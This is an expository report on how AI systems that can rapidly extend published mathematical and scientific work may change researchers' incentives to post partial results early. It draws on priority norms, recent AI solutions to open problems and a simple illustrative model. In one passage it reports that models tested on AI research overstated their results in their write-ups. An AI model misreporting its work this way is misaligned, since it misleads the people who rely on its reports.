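# How machine-speed research extension could change scientists' incentives to share early work

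## Why scientists share unfinished work, and why they hold it back

Scientists usually solve part of a problem before they solve all of it, and they must then decide whom to tell. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every object of a certain kind has some property. After two years she has a proof for half of the cases and a new method that she suspects will handle the rest, though she cannot yet see how. If she posts the half-proof on a public server, the server will record the date, colleagues will read it, and one of them might spot the missing step. That person might also publish the complete theorem without her. If she waits until she has the full proof, a rival who has never heard of her method might finish first. A biologist with one promising experiment and a year of follow-up work ahead faces much the same choice.

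The mathematician has a partial result, a finding that goes part of the way to a larger goal and that other people could build on. Posting it now would be early sharing, while keeping it private or showing it only to people she trusts would be withholding. Which choice is wiser depends a good deal on how scientists reward one another.

### The reward for being first

Priority means recognition as the first person to obtain a result. Credit means the citations, jobs, prizes and esteem of colleagues that follow from the result. The philosopher Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, treats credit as a stock that a scientist builds up over time and that determines her income and standing. He grants that she may care about other things, such as advancing knowledge or time for a life outside work. But those wishes vary from person to person, while anyone who wants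 a career in science needs credit.

Scientists mostly give the credit to whoever publishes first. Philosophers of science call this the priority rule, and in principle it is harsh. Michael Strevens wrote in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the first discoverer gains at the expense of everyone else working towards the same goal, however close they had come. Felipe Romero writes in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that second runners get "little or nothing". François Arago, secretary of the French Academy of Sciences in the nineteenth century, held that finding something at "about the same time" as a rival proved nothing, and that priority might depend on hours or even minutes.

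In practice, scientists who publish second often lose only part of the credit. The biologists Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, point to many cases in which several groups shared the credit for a discovery although their papers came out at different times. They also note that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and that Wallace came to accept that the evidence in *On the Origin of Species* had tied the theory to Darwin's name. Hill and Stein, in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that structural biology teams who lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners.

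Strevens defends the priority rule as a way of spreading effort across research programmes. When many people work on one approach, a newcomer has little chance of arriving first, so she has reason to try something else. Romero objects that this defence assumes that published findings hold up when repeated. The rule gives scientists little reason to repeat them, since whoever repeats a discovery comes second.

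A researcher is scooped when someone else makes public a result the researcher was still working on. This needs no bad faith, because a rival can reach the same result without having seen the researcher's work, which is called independent rediscovery. The American sociologist Robert Merton, in a passage reprinted in *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), wrote that the historical record holds thousands of cases of scientists making similar discoveries independently. He thought such discoveries became "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators had turned to the problem. Vale and Hyman think such competition now arises more often, because many more scientists have the same information and pursue the same fairly evident next question. Keeping unfinished work private therefore protects a researcher from being scooped less than it might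 seem to.

### Findings that belong to everyone

Concern for priority alone doesn't easily explain why scientists talk about unfinished work. Merton also gave the standard account of why they share. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he described four norms that scientists hold one another to. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness means that scientists, whatever their motives, answer to expert colleagues who can check their claims, so self-serving claims rarely succeed. Organised scepticism is the habit of suspending judgement until the evidence is in. The fourth norm, which Merton called "communism", in quotation marks, is the common ownership of findings.

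Merton reasoned that a discovery belongs to the community because it always rests on other people's work, much of it done by earlier generations. The discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could control who used it. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and Merton's example of an offender is the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, who did not communicate important discoveries. People admired Cavendish's talent, and perhaps his modesty too, but Merton thought the modesty "seriously misplaced" because scientists have a moral obligation to share. This view is much older than Merton's essay. He cites the French scholar Réaumur, who published trade secrets about making steel and answered complaints by asking whether our discoveries are really so much our own that the public has no right to them.

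Merton argued that common ownership of findings makes scientists quarrel more fiercely over who was first, because recognition is the only property a scientist has in her discovery. Newton and Leibniz fought over who invented the calculus, and their nations joined in, though nobody disputed that anyone was free to use it. Merton called this arrangement "competitive cooperation", in which scientists compete to produce findings that everyone then shares.

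In surveys that Heesen cites, more than 90 percent of scientists recognise the norm of sharing, and a smaller majority consistently act on it.

The arrangement works well for finished discoveries, because a scientist earns recognition by fulfilling her duty to publish. It works less well for unfinished work such as a half-proof. Strevens, in later work that Heesen discusses, argues that the priority rule motivates a scientist to keep her data, techniques and early hypotheses secret until she has made her discovery, and then to publish everything promptly. Secrecy does the most harm before the discovery, when other people's help could speed up the work. He concludes that sharing has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all scientists shared, yet each does better by not sharing. On this view, scientists share early only because the community expects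 it of them.

Heesen disagrees, arguing that big discoveries often break down into smaller publishable ones, and that a scientist earns credit for each piece as she publishes it. He backs this with a game-theoretic model in which sharing is often worthwhile even for someone who cares only about credit. But when she publishes a piece, she gives up the head start it gave her towards the larger discovery, a trade-off that Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) also describe in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes made that trade-off when they published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one. Other teams read it and set to work, and Heesen thinks this is at least part of the reason Schawlow and Townes lost the race to build a working device.

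Bergstrom and colleagues argue that sharing partial results can slow a field down, a point that advocates of openness tend to overlook. Some researchers who would have worked on a problem until it was solved, if only the complete solution earned credit, may instead publish the easy stages and move on.

### From conversation to journal article

Scientists have more options than posting their work or keeping it secret, because work becomes known gradually. Vale and Hyman say that priority requires both disclosure, the release of the work to the world, and validation, in which other scientists decide whether the work is right and whether it matters. No office registers discoveries or rules on claims to them, as patent offices do for inventions. Priority instead depends on how scientists cite and discuss one another's work, and it can take years to establish. A scientist who shares a partial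 result therefore relies on whoever completes it to give her credit.

Scientists first share unfinished work in private conversation, typically with a colleague down the corridor or a friend in the same field. This is the easiest way to find out that an idea is wrong, and many collaborations start there. But these conversations leave no public record, so they don't help a scientist claim priority.

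A seminar or conference talk reaches more people and brings more criticism. Several decades ago, a talk could settle priority in some fields. Vale and Hyman recall a time when all of molecular biology could gather at one meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. That is no longer possible, and a talk seldom leaves a lasting record or includes enough data and methods for others to check the work. Vale and Hyman observe that speakers increasingly present work they have already published or are about to publish. In mathematics, talks also help explain major results after publication. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a custom in which mathematicians who make major advances travel to other institutions to explain what they did and answer questions.

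Announcing a result in a talk can also discourage others from working on it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes adding what he considers his best theorem to the last slide of his last invited conference talk, as an informal remark without a proof. He had already left academia for a startup and hoped that some young mathematician would write up the result properly. The remark gave others too little to build on, and he now thinks he killed their incentive to write it up because he had already claimed the result.

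A preprint is a paper that its author posts publicly before journal peer review, with a date that can support a claim to priority. The best-known server is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991 and which now serves physics, mathematics and computer science. Servers for biology, such as bioRxiv, are newer. The author decides when to post, readers pay nothing, and corrections can arrive before the journal version is final. But other scientists may not notice a preprint. Vale and Hyman wrote in 2016 that physicists habitually checked arXiv every morning, whereas some biologists feared that rivals would ignore a preprint and not cite it, so that posting would lead to the scooping it was meant to prevent.

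Journal publication gives a paper its first formal validation, because two or more colleagues have looked for errors in it. A widely read journal also draws attention that leads to citations, grants and jobs. But publishing this way takes time and reduces the author's control. Publication can come anywhere from a few weeks to more than two years after submission, and most journals keep no public record of the original submission that the author could later point to.

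Vale and Hyman were writing about completed studies, and they warn that rushing out small, incomplete pieces damages a scientist's reputation. The line between complete and incomplete work is less clear in mathematics, where a full and correct proof of a special case can also be half of a general theorem. The mathematician's preprint could be finished work by every standard of her field and still give others an opening to prove the whole theorem.

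Scientists also share questions they have not answered. Someone who publishes an open problem list, a collection of unsolved questions meant to guide other researchers, gives away good questions and trusts that the field will benefit. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online list of the many problems left by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reported that Bloom hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult questions. He also worked out the most sensible meaning where Erdős's wording was unclear. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved", some of them because someone noticed that the solution had existed for years.

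### What AI can speed up

All of this assumes that other people need time to extend shared work, meaning to take up a partial result or question and carry it further. Extension used to take months or years, because a competent rival had to read the paper, learn the method and fail a few times. Meanwhile the author, who knew the method best, kept working. In machine-speed extension, AI systems do most of the work, in hours or days. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. A public quarrel also broke out that month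 over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Live Science covered it for the general press in *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*.

In remarks that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted on his blog, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort that exhausts the problem before the original project has reached its potential. He feared that this would give researchers reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would go against centuries of open science.

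By Merton's communal norm, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong, since the theorem is proved and everyone may use it. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, takes roughly this view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI make the discoveries, though he says that he too fears for his job. The communal argument weakens, however, if authors respond by withholding work, since rivals and their machines can extend only what somebody has shared.

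Whether authors will respond that way depends on which work AI speeds up. It may speed up the author's own work. If the mathematician can give her remaining cases to a model and have a proof within the week, she needs less help from colleagues and loses little by waiting until the theorem is complete. AI may also speed up independent rediscovery by rivals who have never seen her work. Each week she waits then becomes riskier and a dated preprint becomes more valuable, so she has reason to post at once. But AI may also speed up extension by rivals who found the method they lacked in her preprint, which gives her a reason to hold it back.

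The three also need not speed up by the same amount. The *Responsible Release* recommendations criticize some AI companies for testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that most scientists cannot use. An author without such a model may see her rivals' work speed up much more than her own.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell rediscovery from extension. If a complete proof appears two days after her preprint, readers will suspect extension, although the rival's system may have been running for a month. Work prompted by the rumours that worry Tao falls somewhere between the two. People who hear a rumour don't learn a method, but they do learn that a capable mathematician expects the problem to be solvable, which helps them decide where to use a large amount of computing power.

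## How fast AI can now extend published work

In the autumn of 2026, Dave Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, found that AI models could produce what looked like solutions to open problems in his field without any mathematical input from him. He describes the test in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026). His field, algebraic combinatorics, uses algebra to study counting problems, and its researchers share unsolved problems publicly. The University of Minnesota hosted a conference on them in 2022, and the mathematician Sam Hopkins maintains a blog where he and others post more.

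Anderson gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, links to the conference proceedings and the blog, and asked which three problems were most suitable for it to attempt on its own. He then put three problems from the blog to a mix of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both of which anyone can pay to use. All three problems had been online since September 2019. One concerned the cohomology of the Grassmannian, an algebraic description of a much-studied geometric space. Another concerned the Schur cone and the cone of log-concavity, and the third concerned counting matrices over finite number systems.

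His opening prompt pointed the model to a folder containing the problem, asked for a proof or a counterexample, told the model to write code only where necessary, and invited questions about anything ambiguous. After that he typed variations on "Keep going!" The models produced solutions to the cone problem and the matrix problem in a couple of hours each. They struggled with the Grassmannian problem and claimed only some progress.

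Anderson writes "solved" in quotation marks because he had neither checked the arguments carefully nor verified them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He says only that he might well have called the papers worth refereeing if a journal editor had asked him for a quick opinion. The three problems were also picked because they seemed ripe, so the test doesn't show how much of the list AI could solve. It does show that an attempt now takes an afternoon and a subscription, and requires no ideas about the problem. Anderson published his transcripts and expects many people to do the same.

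A year earlier, similar results took much more of a person's time. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question about an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov had proposed in 1983. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct steps, so Ryu checked each proof and fed the correct steps back. He needed about 12 hours over three days to prove a simplified version, and a few more days for the full result.

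Authors can also use AI to speed up their own work. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in one day routine work that would once have taken him weeks. Twice, GPT-5.6 Pro solved on its first attempt a problem that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had already spent considerable time on. He was glad to see the problems solved but found the experience "not particularly pleasant". Many mathematicians were still using AI more cautiously in July 2026, when Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of them for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. They most often mentioned using it to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature.

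### One disproof and what followed it

The unit distance problem shows how quickly people and machines now take up a published result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the number grows no faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. The model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. It uses number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not built it for this one.

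Outside mathematicians checked the proof before the announcement. Nine of them, including Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom, published a shorter, human-verified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Will Sawin of Princeton showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

Within days, Anthropic employees reported that their model Claude Mythos could also solve the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to several isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarise the approaches, and passed the summary to more copies that worked independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, but reportedly also found OpenAI's. The mathematician Daniel Litt called its result "a bit worse". Anthropic's team already knew that a counterexample existed, whereas most experts had believed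 the conjecture when OpenAI's model attempted it.

People extended the result almost as fast. About a week after the announcement, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used number fields to disprove, for real numbers, another conjecture, by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi. It held that for any finite set $A$ of numbers, at least one of the set of sums of two members and the set of products of two members must have close to $|A|^2$ members, where $|A|$ is the size of $A$. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) gives arbitrarily large sets $A$ for which both have at most $|A|^{2-c}$ members, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. The four credit the OpenAI counterexample with prompting them to return to the idea.

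The mathematician Boris Alexeev then gave GPT-5.5 Pro the unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach on the sum-product conjecture, and it produced a proof. This is the simplest form of machine-speed extension, in which a person gives a model a published argument and a new problem to apply it to.

In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Yichen Huang (2026) tested the same model with much less to work from. He used a version from April 2026, before either proof was public, and switched off web search. He gave it the exact statement of the theorem, told it that mathematicians had recently proved it, and asked for a plan, a full proof and a critical review of that proof, in that order. The model produced a correct proof in seven of eight runs, and Huang verified all seven himself. In the eighth, it identified the gap that it could not close.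 An average run used about 132,000 reasoning tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use.

Huang's runs count as independent rediscovery because the model had seen neither the human proof nor the unit distance construction. Two of the seven proofs used a construction unlike any in the public proofs. An author who announces a theorem but keeps the method private may therefore protect less than she hopes, since for this problem the model had only to be given a precise statement and told that it was true. Huang points out that someone who didn't know whether a conjecture was true could have the model attempt a proof and a disproof separately, for about twice the computation. But that person also wouldn't know that the model could solve the problem, and would use as much computation on many problems it couldn't solve.

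### From single problems to hundreds

By then, companies were running models through whole lists of problems. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures marked open on Bloom's site, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the agent's proofs needed little human checking because it also wrote them out in full in Lean.

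Hobbyists with public models were getting results too, and Bloom was surprised by how many of the solutions were theirs. Liam Price, who left college before finishing, would ask a chatbot for a proof, have a fresh copy check it, and repeat until the proof seemed to hold. He can't verify the proofs himself, so he depends on his friend Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, to find mathematicians who will. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that they had solved an Erdős problem, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Within two weeks, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem that was still open.

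In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. Several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of Astra, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens to find all ten solutions would cost roughly 2,000 dollars at the company's public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the Lean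 files leave no step unproven. The 2,000 dollars covers only the successes, and OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems and failed, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

One of the ten results concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of how well two players who share quantum effects can do when they play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he spent a couple of years on the subject as a graduate student and that the outcome is among the work he is proudest of. He says this batch of results "hits home" in a way that earlier announcements had not.

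Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude extended a long series of published partial results on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on one line. Over decades, mathematicians had raised the share of zeros they could prove to be on that line to 41.6 percent. Asked to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis, Claude didn't prove it, but it drew on that earlier research to raise the share to 67.2 percent. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the argument, and Claude also produced a version that a computer can check.

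The Navier–Stokes solution and the dispute over it came in September. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a paper. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the 4,000. It proved special cases of another 27 percent of the 372, and others can now extend those partial results.

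Most of these proofs took little human effort to find. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000 per result.

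### How much of this anyone has checked

OpenAI had verified the main results of 300 of the October papers (about 42 percent) in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). By 8 October it had also revised more than a dozen papers and removed three because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues count 14 repairs and consider that normal for frontier research.

A Lean check shows that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the release. The release's most striking paper proves in 199 pages that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is easy to compare with the original question because it is nine lines long and takes the function's definition from Lean's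 standard mathematics library. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the computer check. This result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. Four other papers in the release already cite it.

The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem also builds on other machine results, relying on two papers in the same release. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

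Proofs that haven't been checked in Lean need human readers, and Bloom says that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. A rival who posts a machine's proof of another author's conjecture may have a dated claim to the result within hours, but acceptance can take much longer without a Lean check.

### Guessing the next step in other sciences

In most other sciences, a computer can't settle whether an extension is right, and carrying one out often takes a laboratory. The evidence in those fields is about whether a model can propose the next idea.

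Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzles in their own preprints. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, 68 percent in biology, 20 percent in medicine and the rest in social science and chemistry. They left out arXiv because models train on its papers and might repeat an author's ideas from memory. A model extracted each preprint's scientific puzzle, background facts and hypotheses. The researchers then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 language models and asked for new hypotheses. Each author received five clearly different hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, how likely they were to be true, and the author's willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

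Authors were more willing to pursue a hypothesis the more it resembled their own. They rated similar hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Likelihood mattered most, with each extra point raising willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as worse. Social science hypotheses received the lowest ratings, although the differences between fields were small.

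These ratings measure how appealing the ideas were, and nobody in the study carried them out. But the models worked from material in the preprints, which a rival could also give them. The simpler models, which answer without reasoning at length first, tended to propose similar hypotheses, so rivals who use them may be more likely to choose the same next experiment. Reasoning models proposed hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors.

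The models seldom proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8 percent of papers, and in 90.6 percent of those cases no model proposed any such hypothesis. A scientist who plans to show next that an effect is absent therefore probably faces less risk from a rival using a chatbot. The models were also poor at choosing between ideas, since their ratings never correlated with the authors' above 0.35. A rival would still need someone with good judgement to pick the hypothesis worth a year of work. However, a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings outperformed existing AI judges by up to 27 percent.

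*PreScience* (2026), a benchmark built by Ai2 with the University of Chicago, tests whether models can predict the papers that researchers will write. It covers about 100,000 papers published between October 2023 and October 2025 in seven areas of AI research. The models must predict who will work together, which earlier papers a team will build on, what the new paper will contribute, and how many citations it will collect in its first year. To predict the contribution, a model is given the team and the earlier papers and writes a title and abstract. Another model then scores from 1 to 10 how closely they match the real ones. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, averaged about 5.6, while a simple paraphrase of the real abstract scored much higher.

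Ai2 also simulated a year of research by adding each month's generated papers to the literature for the next month. The simulated papers grew more alike and covered a narrower range of ideas than the real ones. Models at GPT-5's level were better at guessing a team's general direction than its specific finding, which gives an author some protection in fields where several next steps look equally plausible. But newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and Ai2 found that newer models generally did modestly better.

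### Research that AI has not managed to complete

Tests on AI research can measure how well models develop ideas separately from laboratory work, because models can run the experiments on computers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

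The difference from mathematics is probably due to how clearly the goal was defined. Huang's model had an exact statement to prove, and any competent reader could tell whether it had succeeded. Epoch AI's models had to decide which experiments to run and when a gain was real. Their task was also harder than extension usually is, because a rival who reads a preprint already has the method. The test is therefore more reassuring for an author who keeps a method private than for one who has posted it.

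Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested a situation closer to that of a scientist with unfinished work. They gave AI agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected the agents' results on both.

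## When posting a partial result pays: a simple model

A mathematician's decision to post half a proof depends on how fast a rival could finish it after reading her preprint and how fast the rival could prove the theorem without her. AI can increase either speed. The model below is this report's own illustration of how the two speeds trade off against the credit at stake.

Suppose the partial result brings credit $a$ to whoever makes it public first, and the finished theorem brings a further $b$. The author finishes at rate $m$ per year, so on average she needs $1/m$ years. A single rival finishes at rate $r_0$ if she keeps the partial result private, and at a higher rate $r_1$ if she posts it. The rate $r_0$ describes independent rediscovery, and the difference $r_1 - r_0$ is how much her preprint speeds up the rival.

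Both finishing times are random, and a researcher who has worked for a year has the same expected time remaining as when she started. This assumption is crude, but Heesen makes it in his model and cites studies in which scientists' output of papers and patents fits it quite well. It also keeps the arithmetic simple, because the author's chance of finishing first is her rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

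If she posts, she earns $a$ at once and then races for $b$. She can expect

$$a + b\,\frac{m}{m+r_1}.$$

If she holds the result back, she earns everything when she finishes first and nothing when the rival does. She can expect

$$(a+b)\,\frac{m}{m+r_0}.$$

Posting makes sure of $a$, which a rival working independently might otherwise take, but it lowers her chance of winning $b$. Comparing the two sums shows that posting pays better when

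$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{m\,(r_1-r_0)}{r_0\,(m+r_1)}.$$

The right-hand side is a threshold. When it is low, even a modest partial result is worth posting. If nobody could find the result independently, $r_0$ would be close to zero, so the threshold would be very large and she should not post. If the preprint gave rivals no help, $r_1$ would equal $r_0$, so the threshold would be zero and she should always post.

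In 1610, Galileo reported his sighting of Saturn as a "triple star" in an anagram, which let him claim priority without giving rivals the idea. After Huang's test, a mathematician who announces only the statement of her theorem can't count on the same protection.

### Four cases

The rates in this table are round numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Situation | $m$ | $r_0$ | $r_1$ | Author's chance of finishing first if she holds | Her chance if she posts | Threshold for $a/b$ |
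|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 83% | 67% | 1 |
| Only extension is faster | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 83% | 2% | about 4.9 |
| Extension and rediscovery are both faster | 1 | 2 | 50 | 33% | 2% | about 0.47 |
| Everyone is 50 times faster | 50 | 10 | 25 | 83% | 67% | 1 |

Before AI, the author needs a year on average to finish, while the rival needs five years from scratch or two with her preprint. Posting then pays only if the partial result earns at least as much as the remaining step, a threshold of 1. If the remaining step is worth twice as much as the partial result ($a=1$, $b=2$), posting brings her 2.33 on average and holding brings 2.5, so she should hold, though the difference is small.

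When AI speeds up only extension, a rival who has her method can finish in about a week, but a rival without it still needs five years. If she posts, she keeps $a$ and practically gives up $b$, so posting is worthwhile only if the partial result is worth nearly five times as much as the finish. Few partial results are. Cutting the rival's time from a week to an hour would make little difference to her, because this threshold approaches $m/r_0$, which is 5 here, as $r_1$ grows.

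Now suppose AI also speeds up independent rediscovery, so that a rival who has never seen her preprint needs six months on average. She would still almost certainly lose the finished theorem if she posted, but now she would win only one race in three if she held the result back. The threshold drops to about 0.47, lower than it was before AI, so she has more reason to post. But she is worse off. If the two steps are worth 1 each, she could expect 1.67 before AI, and now she can expect 1.02 by posting and 0.67 by holding.

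When everyone speeds up equally, the threshold doesn't move, because it depends only on the rates relative to one another. But if she holds her partial result, the average time until somebody finishes falls from ten months to six days.

If only the author speeds up, with $m$ at 50 and the rival still working at pre-AI rates, the threshold rises to about 1.5. But she then wins more than 98 percent of races whether or not she posts, so the choice makes little difference.

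A field's row depends on whether the hard part is finding the method or carrying it out. Huang's runs suggest that $r_0$ is rising quickly in mathematics, at least for problems with an exact statement that people expect to be true. Tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that rediscovery is still slow in AI research, and nobody has shown that extension takes only a week there.

### What the four cases leave out

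Comments on a preprint can also speed up its author. Before AI, if they raise her rate from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. If they raise it to 2.5, the threshold falls to zero and she should post however little credit the partial result earns. Against a rival who can finish in a week, raising her rate from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold only from 4.9 to 4.8.

Colleagues may also think better of her for sharing. Before AI, she would get $a$ five times out of six even if she held the result back, so posting adds only $a/6$ on average. She gains a reputation for generosity only if she posts, so one unit of it counts as much in her decision as six units of $a$. Harm to her reputation counts just as heavily if colleagues regard the preprint as hasty, which is the risk Vale and Hyman warn about.

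The model also assumes that she keeps all of $a$ after posting, even if the rival completes the theorem a week later. In that case, many colleagues will hear of the complete theorem first and may never look at the preprint. Suppose extension and rediscovery are both faster, the two steps are worth the same, and she keeps only a fraction of $a$ when the rival finishes first. Posting is then better than holding only if that fraction is above 64 percent. Faster rediscovery therefore favours posting only where authors keep most of the credit for a partial result after someone else completes it.

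A milder priority rule does not change the threshold. Suppose, for example, that a scientist who loses a race still gets half the credit for what she lost. This halves both the expected loss from holding a result and the expected loss from posting it, so the better choice stays the same, but less credit is at stake.

Researchers have more reason to post partial results when they expect to deal with each other again. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, saw such repeated dealings, and the norms they support, as a remedy for the inefficiencies of the priority system. An author who shares today can expect others to share with her next year, and a colleague who uses her result to complete the last step without acknowledging her may find that people stop talking to him. A company that runs a model through hundreds of open problems deals with most of their authors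 only once, so it has little to lose by not acknowledging them.

More rivals can raise or lower the threshold. If five equally fast rivals are already at work before AI, their rates add up to 1 without the preprint and 2.5 with it. The threshold then falls from 1 to about 0.43, because somebody will probably find the result anyway. If there is one rival and the preprint attracts four more, only $r_1$ rises, to 2.5, and the threshold rises to about 3.3. Posting half a proof of a famous conjecture is more like the first case, and posting a promising idea about a question nobody was studying is more like the second.

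A preprint might also scare rivals off. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* analyses a research contest between firms in which the leader can disclose an intermediate result to persuade a competitor to drop out. When the firms' products compete only weakly, the leader discloses results that are promising enough, but may keep very good ones secret. The more the disclosure helps the competitor, the more secretive the leader becomes. If the rival drops out, $r_1$ falls below $r_0$ and posting is always worthwhile. But rivals drop out to avoid the expense of staying in the race, and a rival whose attempt costs a few hundred dollars of computing saves little by quitting.

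Finally, the author can show her work to a few people. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes giving data or materials to one colleague from reporting results to the whole community, for example at a conference. In the illustrative model, two equally fast authors who pool their work behave like one author with $m=2$. Before AI, this raises the threshold from 1 to 1.2, so the pair has slightly more reason than a lone author to keep the result from everyone else. Private sharing also gives her some of the benefit of comments without a public preprint, though a colleague she confides in may tell others.

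### Easy last steps and hard ones

Economists described how rewarding priority can both encourage and discourage disclosure before anyone put that tension into a formula of this kind. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, asked whether rewarding priority is compatible with the norm of disclosure. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), drawing on their work, describe the priority rule as what gives scientists an incentive to disclose. But Dasgupta and David had written in 1994 that the rule also pits full disclosure against "the individualistic competitive urge to win priority races".

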